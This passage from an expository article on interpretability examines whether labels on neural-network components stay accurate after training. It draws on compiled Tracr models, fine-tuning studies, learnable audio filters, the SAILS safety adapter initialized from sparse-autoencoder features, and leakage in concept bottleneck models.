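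For a program that sorts numbers, by contrast, the compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the compiled model's stayed around 0.8. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the variable that holds each number's target position. The compiled model used a separate dimension for each position, so third place out of five would be $(0, 0, 1, 0, 0)$. The compressed model seemed to store the position as a quantity along a single dimension. It still computed a target position, but someone looking for "third place" in its old dimension would not have found it.

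Compression forces some change in the encoding, because 14 perpendicular directions do not fit into 6 dimensions. The experiment therefore doesn't show that training at the original width would also have changed it. Still, it shows that labels can become outdated despite near-perfect accuracy and a loss that penalizes differences at every layer.

More recent work has made both the training and the comparison stricter. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) starts from compiled programs and trains models with more realistic weights to match the effects of interventions. Changing a variable in the compiled model and making the corresponding change in the new model should affect the answer in the same way. Matching only layer outputs would not test how a variable affects the answer.

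*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) compiles two programs that detect an "a" followed directly by a "b". One uses a single joint rule, and the other checks separately for a previous "a" and a current "b". Their outputs agree at all 98 positions in the 30 possible strings of one to four letters. A loss based on these outputs would be the same for both programs, so matching the outputs is not enough to keep a label accurate if it fits only one of them.

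### Fine-tuning a known program

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained compiled transformers on new tasks, which the compression experiment did not do. One transformer counted the a's in a string by attending to them, and they fine-tuned it to count b's. Another found the letter of a given rank in alphabetical order by sorting the letters in an early block and reading off the right one in a later block. They fine-tuned that model to find a letter of a different rank, for which the sorting step is still useful.

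The learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, made a large difference. The table gives results for strings whose counts or ranks had no artificial relation to one another.

| Learning rate | Accuracy at counting b's | Old attention to a's | Accuracy at finding the new rank | Old sorting step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | distorted | 99.3% | distorted |
| 0.01 | 98.8% | kept, with attention to b's added | 52.6% | distorted |
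| 0.001 | 27.2% | kept | 28.5% | distorted |
| 0.0001 | 28.7% | kept | 91.1% | kept |

At a rate of 0.01, the counting model learned its new task and still attended to a's, as the label of its original mechanism would suggest. At 0.1, it learned the task by replacing that mechanism. The sorting model was more fragile and kept its sorting step only at the lowest rate. The highest rate distorted that step, but the model reached high accuracy at both rates, so one could not tell from accuracy on the new task whether the step was intact.

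In some runs, Jain and colleagues also gave the counting model a shortcut by training it only on strings with a fixed number more b's than a's. If the difference is one, the model can get the number of b's by counting the a's and adding one. At a rate of 0.01, the model answered 98.3% of such strings correctly but only 0.2% of ordinary strings, and it paid almost no attention to b's. Deleting a single weight raised its accuracy at counting a's by more than 60 percentage points.

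Jain and colleagues call this kind of addition a wrapper, a small change on top of an otherwise unchanged mechanism. The old label was still accurate, because the component still counted a's, but the label left out the constant that the model had learned in fine-tuning. Renaming the component a counter of b's, to match the new task, would have been an error that the training strings could not expose.

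They also looked for wrappers in models that had learned their original skills by training. They trained small transformers on strings from an artificial grammar, with tasks such as counting a letter, and then fine-tuned them to count b's. In one setting, 99.9% of the original counting examples were for a's. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate with the shortcut present, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the ability to count a's.

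Retraining also restored the skill, but the speed depended on the original training. The fine-tuned models relearned to count a's in 100 to 1,000 steps if that training had included many examples of counting b's, and in about 3,000 if it had included hardly any. A comparison model that had first learned to count b's took 4,500 steps to learn to count a's, and succeeded only at the higher of two learning rates. The difference between 3,000 and 4,500 steps is fairly weak evidence that an old mechanism survived intact.

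The same test on a language model of 91 million parameters gave a clearer result. Jain and colleagues trained the model to write children's stories, then fine-tuned it in several ways to stop writing plot twists. After one type of fine-tuning, 12% of the stories it wrote when prompted for a twist contained one. Thirty steps of retraining raised this to 56%. A control model that had never been trained on a story with a twist also started at 12% but reached only 31% after 30 steps.

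Fast relearning shows that the weights still contained something useful for the old skill. It does not show which component was responsible, or whether the fine-tuned model was using it before retraining. For the compiled models, attention maps provide some of this missing evidence, because the researchers knew where the original mechanism was.

Jain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities, but only at learning rates well below those of the original training, often 10 to 1,000 times lower. A compiled model had no original training, so it is not obvious whether a rate of 0.01 counts as low for it. The sorting step did not survive even a rate of 0.001.

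*TuCo* (2025) treats a fine-tuned model as the old circuits with new ones added. It measures the contribution of fine-tuning as the difference between the outputs of the fine-tuned layer and the original layer for the same activations. One can compute this difference whether or not the old circuits survived, so it helps measure what fine-tuning added but cannot confirm that the rest stayed the same.

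### Audio filters that hardly move

Speech recognition has long used filters with a readable meaning. A filter bank splits sound into frequency bands, and engineers often space the bands on the mel scale, which follows human perception of pitch and uses narrower bands at low frequencies. *Should Audio Front-ends be Adaptive?* (2025) describes an early trainable version by Sainath and colleagues, who copied mel filters into a network layer and trained it with the rest of the network. LEAF, short for "learnable audio frontend", restricts what the filters can become. Each one is a Gabor filter, a wave that fades in and out along a bell curve:

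$$g(t) = \frac{\exp(-t^2/2s^2)}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\bigl(\cos 2\pi f t + i\,\sin 2\pi f t\bigr).$$

Here $i$ is the imaginary unit, $f$ sets the frequency at the centre of the band, and $s$ determines the band's width. However much training changes $f$ and $s$, the result is still a filter for one band, and a reader can tell which band from their values.

In practice, LEAF's filters don't move much during training. Several research groups had started them on the mel scale and found them still close to it afterward, which could mean that the mel scale was right for the task. Anderson, Kinnunen and Harte (2023) tested this explanation in *Learnable Frontends that do not Learn* by varying the filters' initial spacing. They started LEAF with 40 filters spaced on the mel scale, on the similar bark scale, evenly, or at random, and trained it to detect speech in noise and to identify 397 bird species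 from their songs.

They measured how much each filter changed by treating its frequency response as a probability distribution and computing the Jensen–Shannon distance between the distributions before and after training. The distance is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For speech, the table gives the F1 score, which combines missed and false detections and has a maximum of 1. The table lists scores both for filters frozen at their starting values and for trained filters.

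| Starting filters | Movement, speech | F1, frozen → trained | Movement, birds | Accuracy, frozen → trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.07 | 0.841 → 0.862 | 0.43 | 71.6% → 73.4% |
| Mel | 0.13 | 0.826 → 0.858 | 0.22 | 71.4% → 71.8% |
| Bark | 0.10 | 0.834 → 0.860 | 0.30 | 70.8% → 71.6% |
| Random | 0.23 | 0.802 → 0.807 | 0.51 | 68.1% → 71.5% |

On the speech task, the even, mel and bark filters all stayed near their different starting points and scored about the same, which could mean that all three layouts were good enough. The random filters also kept their overall layout but ended with a clearly lower score, although training could in principle have moved them to any of the better layouts. Filters that stay near their starting point are therefore not necessarily right for the task. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the training procedure gets stuck near its start. On the bird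 task, the filters moved further and the random ones drifted towards even spacing, but the mel filters moved least and still scored below the even ones.

How far the filters moved was also a poor predictor of how much training helped. On speech, training moved the even filters by 0.07 and raised F1 by 0.021, while it moved the random filters three times as far and raised F1 by 0.005.

*Learning neural audio features without supervision* (2022) found that which starting point works better for LEAF depends on whether it trains with labels. When LEAF trained on labelled sounds, a random start worked well, but slightly less well than starting from the mel scale. When it trained without labels, the random start worked better.

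A filter can also stay at its starting frequency because the network does not use it. Training can change a filter only through the later layers that receive its output. If those layers give no weight to a filter centred on 7,000 Hz, the loss has no gradient with respect to that filter, so it stays at exactly 7,000 Hz and contributes nothing, much like the unused weight for courts in the least-squares example. Later layers can also adapt to a badly placed filter, so training may move it less. To find out whether the network uses a filter, a researcher would have to silence it and see whether the predictions change.

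### From small known models to large ones

Experiments with a known start help someone auditing a large model most when they show that a check can fail. Accuracy did not reveal a changed encoding in Tracr's sorting model or a distorted sorting step in the fine-tuned one, and an auditor has no reason to expect it to be more informative in a model whose mechanisms nobody knows. A method's success is less likely to carry over. Lindner and colleagues advise treating compiled models as a minimum bar, so a method that reads them correctly may still fail on a real language model.

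The survival rates do not transfer to large pretrained models either. A compiled model represents every variable in its own directions and contains little besides the program. A large pretrained model may have many other components that could perform the same function, and fine-tuning could shift the computation to them without changing the labelled component.

The architecture also differs. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) lists several of Tracr's assumptions that modern language models violate, including the absence of normalization. Normalization rescales the residual stream before a layer reads it. If a compiled variable has the value 3 and other components double the size of the stream, the next layer may read the variable as about 1.5, even though the variable itself hasn't changed.

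Researchers can now put known mechanisms into ordinary language models, which would make a closer test possible. *A CPU Inside an LLM* writes exact circuits directly into pretrained weights, without training. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) trains a pretrained model to imitate a compiled algorithm layer by layer, so its starting mechanism is less certain. With either method, a researcher could fine-tune the model on an unrelated task, then check whether the inserted mechanism still works and whether the model still relies on it. Studies that follow naturally learned circuits, such as *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025), have to infer the mechanism before and after fine-tuning.

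Another option is to extract the program from the trained weights, as Towell and Shavlik did with rules. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) translates a trained GPT-2-style transformer into a program in a dialect of RASP, then searches for a smaller part of the program that is enough to produce the behaviour. The translation is exact only if the model's normalization behaves linearly. But the program's variables refer to tokens and positions, whose meaning is fixed by the input, so the method does not depend on unit names from before training still being accurate.

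## A safety adapter started from readable directions

An engineer can start an adapter from labelled SAE features and measure how far training rotates them, even though no one can compile a large language model from a known program. Wang and colleagues did this with SAILS, published in December 2025, and reported how safe the trained models became and how far the adapter's starting span moved. No independent replication appears to exist yet.

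### From labelled features to a starting matrix

Wang and colleagues began with conversations in which people tried to provoke an AI assistant into harmful answers. They kept the 16,475 that the attackers had rated as complete failures, because the assistant had behaved safely in those. They used 823 of them to choose features and 11,532 to train the adapter. They also mixed in one general instruction for every four safety examples so that the model would keep its other skills.

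To choose features, they ran safe and unsafe responses through the original model and passed the activations of a layer through a ready-made SAE. Each feature $i$ then received the score

$$\Delta_i = \bigl|\,\text{mean activation on safe responses} - \text{mean activation on unsafe responses}\,\bigr|.$$

They kept the 30% of features with the highest scores. If that means 30% of the whole dictionary, that is about 4,900 features per layer in the small model Gemma 2 2B. The score ignores the sign of the difference, so a feature that is active when the model explains how to build a weapon can score as high as one that is active when the model refuses.

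The next step reduces the selected features' decoder directions to a few perpendicular ones by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions that account for most of the variation in a set. Suppose the set contains only two directions of length one, $d_1$ for "ethical judgments" and $d_2$ for "data privacy", with a cosine of 0.5 between them. PCA returns

$$u_1 = \frac{d_1 + d_2}{\sqrt 3}, \qquad u_2 = d_1 - d_2.$$

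The first direction is an equal mixture of the two concepts, and the second is ethics minus privacy. They account for 75% and 25% of the variation, so the 80% threshold that Wang and colleagues set would keep both. If the cosine between the two concepts were 0.7, the first direction alone would account for 85%, and the threshold would remove the difference between ethics and privacy before training began.

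A further step, QR decomposition, turns any set of columns into perpendicular ones. PCA has already made these columns perpendicular, so QR can change only their signs, and the mixing of features comes from PCA. QR also supplies the directions outside the columns' span, which an optional penalty uses later. With thousands of features mixed instead of two, no column of the result has its own label, so at most the span is readable at the start.

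Wang and colleagues argue that the columns are still interpretable because each is a linear combination of labelled decoder directions. But a dictionary of 16,384 directions normally spans the whole 2,304-dimensional space, so a random vector is also a combination of labelled directions. Such a combination helps a reader only if it uses few directions, and PCA does not select for that.

They then multiply the first 16 columns by 0.1 and put them in $B$, while $A$ keeps its usual random values. Since neither matrix is zero, the adapter changes the model's output from the beginning by adding random amounts of each starting direction. Both matrices also receive gradients at the first step, so the readable directions in $B$ start changing as soon as $A$ does.

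It is less clear how much of the adapter started from readable directions. For Gemma 2 9B, Wang and colleagues chose five of the 42 layers and report training 0.19% of the model's parameters, but elsewhere they give about 0.02%. Prasanth K trained rank-16 adapters for the query, key, value and output matrices of the attention blocks in all 42 layers of the same model, and counted 0.193% of parameters as trainable. Adapting the same four matrices in only five layers would come to 0.02%.

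If the higher figure is right, most of the adapter did not start from readable directions. SAE decoder directions describe the residual stream, and of those four matrices only the output matrix writes to it. An adapter on all four in every layer would make 168 separate updates, at most five of which could have started from labelled directions.

### What the recovery theorems prove

Wang and colleagues support the starting span with a mathematical argument. They model an activation as $h = Ws + \xi$, where the columns of $W$ are the directions of the underlying concepts, $s$ records how active each concept is, and $\xi$ is noise. Exactly $r$ concepts differ in average activity between safe and unsafe responses, and the goal is to recover the span of their directions. The error is

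$$E(\mathcal U, \mathcal V) = \lVert P_{\mathcal U} - P_{\mathcal V}\rVert_F,$$

where $P_{\mathcal U}$ and $P_{\mathcal V}$ project onto the recovered span and the true one.

The first theorem concerns a method without an SAE, which subtracts the average unsafe activation from the average safe one. This gives a single direction inside the true span, and its error is exactly $\sqrt{r-1}$, or 3.87 for 16 concepts, however much data there is. The second theorem concerns the SAE method, whose error is at most

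$$\frac{2\sqrt r\,\nu}{\sigma_0 - \sqrt r\,\nu}.$$

Here $\nu$ bounds the gap between the decoder directions and the true ones, and $\sigma_0$ is larger when the true directions are more distinct from one another. With $r = 16$ and $\sigma_0 = 1$, the error is at most 0.08 when $\nu = 0.01$ and at most 1.33 when $\nu = 0.1$. At $\nu = 0.2$ the bound is 8, which is uninformative because the error between two spans of rank 16 can't exceed 5.66.

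The contrast between the two theorems depends largely on the choice of baseline. Any single direction inside a 16-dimensional span has an error of 3.87. But more than one direction can be extracted from the activations without an SAE, as Subedi and colleagues did when they took eight for each PivotLoRA adapter. So the error floor applies to the difference of averages, not to every method that works on raw activations.

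The second theorem also needs strong assumptions. All concepts other than the chosen $r$ must be equally active, on average, in safe and unsafe responses. This is unlikely to hold, because refusals tend to differ from harmful answers in length, tone and grammar as well as in safety. If the method selects 4,900 features in a space of 2,304 dimensions, some of their directions must also be combinations of others, in which case $\sigma_0$ is zero and the bound gives no guarantee.

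Wang and colleagues repeated the method with a dictionary of about 65,000 features instead of 16,384. In theory, a larger dictionary should separate concepts better, but the share of safe responses fell from 96.8% to 94.6%. They suggest that the larger dictionary split single concepts among several features.

Even if all their assumptions hold, the theorems only describe how well the method finds a span before training. They don't include the loss, the learning rate or the number of steps, so they don't limit where $B$ ends up after training.

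### Safety gains and what could explain them

The trained models became safer. A separate language model graded each response from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance with a harmful request), and Wang and colleagues counted grades 1 and 2 as safe. The table gives the share of safe responses on held-out conversations.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary LoRA | Full fine-tuning | SAILS | Developer's own chat version |
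|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 52.8% | 87.6% | 89.2% | 96.8% | 94.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 57.6% | 92.4% | 92.2% | 99.6% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 92.0% | 92.8% | 99.2% | 97.8% |

SAILS also did better than LoRA on data unlike its training set. On 330 harmful instructions from a separate benchmark, the average grade for Gemma 2 2B was 1.08 with SAILS and 1.46 with LoRA. Under an attack that searches for a string of text to make the model comply, the attack score fell from 24.7 to 15.7. The gains over LoRA on general knowledge and reasoning were smaller, and their size is uncertain. The 2B model scored 0.366 with SAILS in the main results but 0.400 in a later comparison of what appears to be the same configuration. It scored 0.362 with LoRA, and the original model scored 0.431.

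These tests reward refusing harmful requests and answering multiple-choice questions. An adapter that also refused harmless questions from ordinary users could do well on all of them, so good scores don't establish whether the right label is "refuses dangerous requests" or "refuses often."

It is also uncertain how much of the gain came from the labelled directions. SAILS starts $B$ with columns of length 0.1 along those directions, while ordinary LoRA starts it at zero, so the gain could come from the directions or from the scale. A control with random perpendicular columns of the same length would separate the two effects. The control is worth running because Subedi and colleagues cite work on starting LoRA with directions taken from the pretrained weights, and that work attributes most of the gain to larger updates, not to the directions chosen.

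The amount of training data suggests the same conclusion. Subedi and colleagues found that a well-chosen direction helped most when the activations had more than about ten dimensions per training example. SAILS had only about 0.2, with 2,304 dimensions and 11,532 examples. However, Subedi and colleagues studied the rows of $A$ in text classification, so their result may not carry over to the columns of $B$ in a chatbot.

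The choice of layers mattered as much as the choice of method. On Gemma 2 2B, starting the adapter in layer 10 alone gave 92.8% safe responses and layer 20 alone gave 96.2%, but the two together gave 86.6%, slightly below ordinary LoRA. The 9.6-point drop from layer 20 alone is larger than the gap between SAILS and LoRA on that model. It may reflect an interaction between the layers or variation between runs, and the published tables can't settle which because they give only one figure per setting. Still, SAILS led LoRA by at least seven points on all three models, which would be unlikely if the lead were noise.

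Some of the figures are inconsistent. A response graded 5 is not safe, so the share of safe responses and the share graded 5 cannot add up to more than 100%, but they do in four of the six rows of the rank comparison. At rank 32, for example, 96.8% of responses are safe and 6.6% are graded 5.

Wang and colleagues also tested an optional penalty meant to keep the adapter near its starting span. They report all four combinations for Gemma 2 2B.

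| Readable start | Penalty | Safe responses | Responses graded 5 | General skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 87.6% | 8.4% | 0.362 |
| Yes | No | 96.8% | 2.6% | 0.400 |
| No | Yes | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0.358 |
| Yes | Yes | 95.2% | 3.8% | 0.395 |

Most of the gain came from the starting point, and adding the penalty lowered safety by 1.6 points. Wang and colleagues used the version without a penalty for their main results, so those safety figures come from an adapter that could move outside its readable span during training. They recommend the penalized version to anyone who cares most about interpretability.

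### How far the span turned

The free adapters did leave it, by a wide margin. Wang and colleagues compared the span of $B$ before and after training and report the Grassmann distance and the average principal angle. They don't report overlap, but an approximate value follows if all 16 angles are equal to the average. For Gemma 2 2B this gives

$$\cos^2(40.76^\circ) \approx 0.57.$$

The table applies the same assumption throughout. Chance is the expected overlap of two random spans of rank 16.

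| Model | Training | Average angle | Grassmann distance | Approximate overlap | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Free | 40.76° | 3.27 | 57% | 0.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Penalized | 10.19° | 0.82 | 97% | 0.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Free | 53.67° | 4.03 | 35% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Penalized | 13.42° | 1.01 | 95% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free | 44.15° | 3.52 | 51% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Penalized | 11.04° | 0.88 | 96% | 0.4% |

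The angles cannot have been equal, because sixteen angles of 40.76° would give a distance of 2.85, and the reported distance is 3.27. Some directions turned much more than others. The average angle and the distance together still limit the possible overlap. For a given average and distance, overlap is lowest when some directions stay in place and the rest turn by the same angle, and highest when some turn by 90° and the rest turn by the same smaller angle. The overlap is therefore between 51% and 62% for Gemma 2 2B, 33% and 42% for Gemma 2 9B, and 45% and 57% for Llama. If the published figures are averages over several layers, these ranges are slightly too narrow.

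All of this is far above chance, so the final span clearly depends on where it started. But random columns might also keep half of their span under the same training, much as the random $A$ matrices of Ban and Ji stayed near their start. If they did, the learning rate and the length of the run would explain the 57%, and meaningful directions would persist no better than random ones.

The angle also depends on the factor of 0.1. Suppose training adds a perpendicular vector of length 0.1 to a column. A column that started at length 0.1 turns by 45°, while one that started at length 1 turns by less than 6°. An engineer could therefore report much less drift just by starting with longer columns, even if training added the same unlabelled material.

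Wang and colleagues describe the movement as useful, writing that the adapter "refines within and beyond the initial subspace" to find directions that improve safety. That may well be right, and it fits the ablation, in which the version that moved more was also safer. But if the improvement came from directions beyond the starting span, the features that define that span cannot explain it. An auditor could say at most that about a third of the free 9B adapter's final span, counting each direction equally, lies within the span of the labelled features. The figures don't show whether that third contributes to the improvement in safety.

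### A penalty written on activations

The penalized adapters may solve this problem, since an overlap of 95% or more would leave most of the readable span in place. One reason for caution about relying on them is that, for each model, the penalized distance and angle are both a quarter of their free values after rounding. For example, 40.76 divided by four is 10.19, 53.67 divided by four is 13.42, and 44.15 divided by four is 11.04.

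Distance and average angle come from the same set of angles, so a single ratio per model would account for both. It is harder to explain why three models of different sizes, with different dictionaries, share a ratio so exactly after separate training runs. Wang and colleagues note that the penalized values are about a quarter of the free ones but don't explain why. There could be an ordinary explanation in how they computed or scaled the figures. A replication that measured the spans of newly trained adapters would show whether the ratio is real.

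The formula for the penalty raises a separate question. It is

$$L_{\text{sub}} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{\ell \in T} \lVert P_{\text{orth}}^{(\ell)}\, h_\ell \rVert^2,$$

where $T$ is the set of chosen layers and $P_{\text{orth}}^{(\ell)}$ keeps only the part of a vector outside the starting span. The vector $h_\ell$ is the model's whole activation at layer $\ell$, most of which comes from the frozen model. The formula contains neither $B$ nor the adapter's own contribution.

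Suppose, for example, that activations have two dimensions and the starting span is the horizontal axis. If the frozen model produces $(1, 3)$ and the adapter adds $(1, 0)$, which lies inside the span, the activation is $(2, 3)$ and the penalty is $3^2 = 9$. Changing the adapter's horizontal contribution leaves the penalty at 9. But if the adapter adds $(1, -1)$, the activation becomes $(2, 2)$ and the penalty falls to $2^2 = 4$. The loss therefore favors leaving the span, because only a vertical contribution can cancel the vertical part of the frozen model's activation. Penalizing only the adapter's contribution would discourage leaving the span, as intended, because the penalty would be 0 for $(1, 0)$ and 1 for $(1, -1)$.

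In Gemma 2 2B the penalty covers 2,288 of the 2,304 dimensions, so as published it pushes the model to erase nearly all of its activation. The general-skills score barely changed, which suggests that the penalty had a small weight or that the code applies it to something other than the full activation. Either way, the published formula doesn't explain why $B$ should stay within about 10° of its start.

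### Labels from the original model

The evidence for the labels themselves is reasonable but limited. Wang and colleagues took automatically written descriptions of the selected features and asked a small language model which of them concerned safety. It judged that about 35% did, compared with less than 5% for randomly chosen features. The selection step therefore finds safety features far more often than chance, but nearly two thirds of the features that went into the PCA had descriptions unrelated to safety.

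The paper lists seven examples, including "Moral judgments and ethical considerations" and "Data privacy and user consent". Those two come from layers 1 and 16 of the model, but the 2B adapter was built from layers 5, 10, 15 and 20. Only one of the seven examples, a feature for statements about truth or falsehood, comes from any of those four layers.

A steering test gives causal evidence that the selected features influence safety in the original model, which the SAE was trained on. Wang and colleagues scaled the features up or down while that model answered harmful prompts, and measured how toxic the answers were. Toxicity fell when they scaled the features up by a factor of 1.5 to 2, and rose when they scaled them down by half or more.

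Both kinds of evidence come from the original model, before the adapter was trained. The descriptions are based on texts that activated each feature, and the steering test changed many features together. Neither involves the columns of $B$, which were mixtures from the start and turned by 40° to 54° on average during free training. The steering test would have given the same result whatever the adapter later learned.

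There is even less evidence that the input side is interpretable. The rows of $A$ start as random numbers and training then changes them, so even if a column of $B$ still pointed exactly along "data privacy", the adapter could be adding that direction in response to something unrelated, such as question marks.

### Measurements on the finished adapter

Someone with the trained SAILS adapters could settle most of this without training a new model. The most direct experiment would split the final $B$ into the part inside the starting span and the part outside it,

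$$B = P_{\text{start}}B + (I - P_{\text{start}})B,$$

and run the safety tests with each part alone. If the inside part kept the share of safe responses near 96.8% and the outside part left it near the original 52.8%, the labelled span would be doing the work despite the large angles. The opposite result would mean that the useful part of the adapter was built during training and has no labels. A cheaper measurement on the same prompts is the share of the squared length of $BAx$ that lies in the starting span. Unlike overlap, it gives little weight to directions that the adapter hardly uses.

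Two more training runs would show whether it matters what the starting directions mean. One would start from random columns of length 0.1, and the other from the decoder directions of randomly chosen features. If either run matched SAILS on safety, the gain would not depend on choosing features labeled "safety". If both runs kept as much of their starting spans as SAILS did, that retention would not depend on interpretability. Repeating each run with several random seeds would also show whether the difference between layer choices is noise.

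Labels for the trained components have to come from the trained model. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) studies an adapter that had already learned to reason and describes each of its 448 components from the inputs that activated it most. The components were about as likely as the base model's own neurons to have a single clear meaning. A new SAE trained on the adapter's activations also produced roughly 2,000 features. Neither method required the adapter to start from readable directions. Applying them to SAILS would show whether a component that began in the safety span now responds to dangerous requests, to the word "how", or to nothing recognizable.

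An auditor would also want to know how well the original dictionary describes what the adapter adds. Prasanth K tested this for ordinary LoRA adapters by passing the change in activations through the base model's SAEs. At every layer and rank, the reconstruction error was larger than the change itself, so an all-zero reconstruction would have been more accurate. The method may explain part of this failure, because the SAEs were trained to reconstruct whole activations, not small differences between them. A fairer test for SAILS would encode the activations before and after adaptation separately and compare the features. Repeating the steering test in the adapted model would then show whether those features still have the effects their labels describe.

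## Concept bottleneck models and information leakage

The main version of SAILS had no loss term for its labels. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has one, the concept loss, which penalizes wrong concept scores throughout training. If a label can become misleading despite this loss, there is even less reason to trust a label after training without one.

Leakage occurs when a concept's score carries information beyond the concept itself, which the predictor then uses. This can happen even if the score matches its concept on every example. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatments from biopsies, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the biopsy concepts record. Training may then put signs of spread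 into the tumour-grade score. A doctor who corrects the grade would unknowingly overwrite that information too, and the recommendation could change for reasons unrelated to the grade.

Leakage and drift can occur separately. A score can leak from the start and never change. It can also drift without leaking, for example if training made the "black wings" score zero for every bird.

### Three ways to train the two parts

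In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) compared three ways to train the concept encoder $g$ and the predictor $f$. Here $x$ is the input, $c$ the annotated concepts and $y$ the correct output.

| Training | Encoder minimizes | Predictor minimizes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | $L_c(g(x), c)$ | $L_y(f(c), y)$ |
| Sequential | $L_c(g(x), c)$ | $L_y(f(g(x)), y)$, after the encoder is finished |
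| Joint | $\lambda L_c(g(x), c) + L_y(f(g(x)), y)$ | the same sum |

All three methods were about as accurate on the task as an ordinary network, but they differ in how easily leakage can occur. In independent training, the predictor trains only on the annotators' zeros and ones, so it can't learn to use the difference between a score of 0.6 and one of 0.9. In sequential training, it trains on the encoder's actual scores and can exploit any information they contain, but the encoder still learns nothing from the task. In joint training, the task loss changes the encoder as well. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count, and at $\lambda = 0$ joint training becomes free training.

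### A perfectly accurate concept that leaks

Suppose the concept $c$ is whether a bird has black wings and the task $y$ is whether it migrates. Half the birds have black wings, half migrate, and the two are independent, so the four combinations are equally common. The encoder gives these scores:

| Black wings ($c$) | Migrates ($y$) | Score | Score after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
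| 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

Rounding gives the right wing colour every time, so concept accuracy is 100%. Wing colour is unrelated to migration, so a predictor given only the true wing colour would be right 50% of the time. But a predictor that outputs "migrates" for 0.4 and 0.9 and "stays" for 0.1 and 0.6 is right every time.

The leakage becomes visible when a user intervenes on the concept scores. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses a common intervention method, which sets a score to its 5th percentile if the concept is absent and to its 95th if it is present. Here those values are 0.1 and 0.9. Suppose a user confirms the wing colour of every bird, which the rounded scores already gave correctly. Each 0.4 becomes 0.1 and each 0.6 becomes 0.9. The predictor then outputs "migrates" for every black-winged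 bird and "stays" for all the others, and its accuracy falls to 50%.

The concept loss penalizes these scores, but too weakly to prevent them when its weight $\lambda$ is small. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss, a score of 0.9 for a concept that is present gives a loss of $-\ln 0.9 = 0.105$, and a score of 0.6 gives 0.511. The scores for absent concepts give the same losses, so the average is 0.308. A clean encoder with confident scores would bring the concept loss close to zero, but its predictor could only guess, giving a task loss of $\ln 2 = 0.693$. The leaky model therefore has the lower total loss whenever $0.308\lambda$ is less than 0.693, or $\lambda$ is below about 2.2.

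Raising $\lambda$ doesn't necessarily stop the leakage, because the scores can move towards 0 and 1 and still differ. With scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.98 and 0.99, the average concept loss is 0.015, and leakage lowers the total loss for any $\lambda$ below about 46. Smaller differences raise this limit, until the predictor can no longer distinguish the scores. Free training removes even the weaker constraint, so the scores for black-winged birds could fall below 0.5 without increasing the loss, and the label would then be wrong as well as incomplete.

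### The first experiments

Two papers in 2021 raised concerns about concept bottleneck models. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and Bhatt (2021) used tools that estimate which parts of an image influence each concept score. They found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. An accurate score for wing colour, for example, might depend on pixels outside the wings. These tools are approximate, and the result concerns what the encoder responds to, so it does not by itself show that the predictor benefits from the extra information.

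Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that soft concepts, which are unrounded scores, encode undesirable extra information. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) describe the best-known experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*. The task was to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, and the only two concepts were "is a 3" and "is a 4". Mahinpei and colleagues then removed every 3 and 4 from the data, so both concepts were false for every image and could not help with the task. The model still reached about 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

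They had trained the parts sequentially, so the task loss could not have added the extra information. Lockhart and colleagues explain where it came from with a simpler dataset that closely resembles the bird example. Its points form four clusters at heights of −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept is whether a point lies in the upper half, and the task label alternates from one cluster to the next. An encoder that learns only the concept separates the halves with a roughly horizontal line. Its score depends on a point's distance from that line, so the four clusters get different scores and the score also reveals the task label.

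A predictor that uses the three most similar training examples reached 85.6% accuracy on this task with soft scores and 49.5% with rounded scores. In another version, the concept was false for every point. The encoder could achieve a low loss by placing its line above all the data, but distances from the line still varied, and soft scores gave 98.1% accuracy. These leaks came from the geometry of the data and the ordinary way of computing a score, without any drift or pressure from the task.

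Rounding removes this kind of leak, but it also discards genuine uncertainty about the concept. Lockhart and colleagues built another dataset in which the concept was impossible to determine for one of the two task classes, so uncertainty about the concept predicted the class. Rounded scores gave only 51.9% accuracy on this dataset. Lockhart and colleagues instead run the encoder many times with randomly chosen neurons switched off, round each result and average the rounded values. This raised accuracy to 95.2% on the new dataset and left it at 49.7% on the four clusters. Averaging the unrounded scores kept the leak, giving 83.7% accuracy on the four clusters.

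It is debatable whether the 95.2% is free of leakage. The predictor uses only uncertainty about the named concept, and a reader could understand that uncertainty. But it predicts the task better than the concept's true value does, so under a strict definition of leakage, it would count as extra information.

Rounding does not always remove leakage completely. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* that Mahinpei and colleagues also found leakage, though weaker, with rounded concepts. The encoder's errors could be one cause. If it mistakes dark brown wings for black ones mainly in migrating birds, the mistakes carry information about migration that a predictor trained on the rounded scores can use.

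### Concepts with no meaning as a baseline

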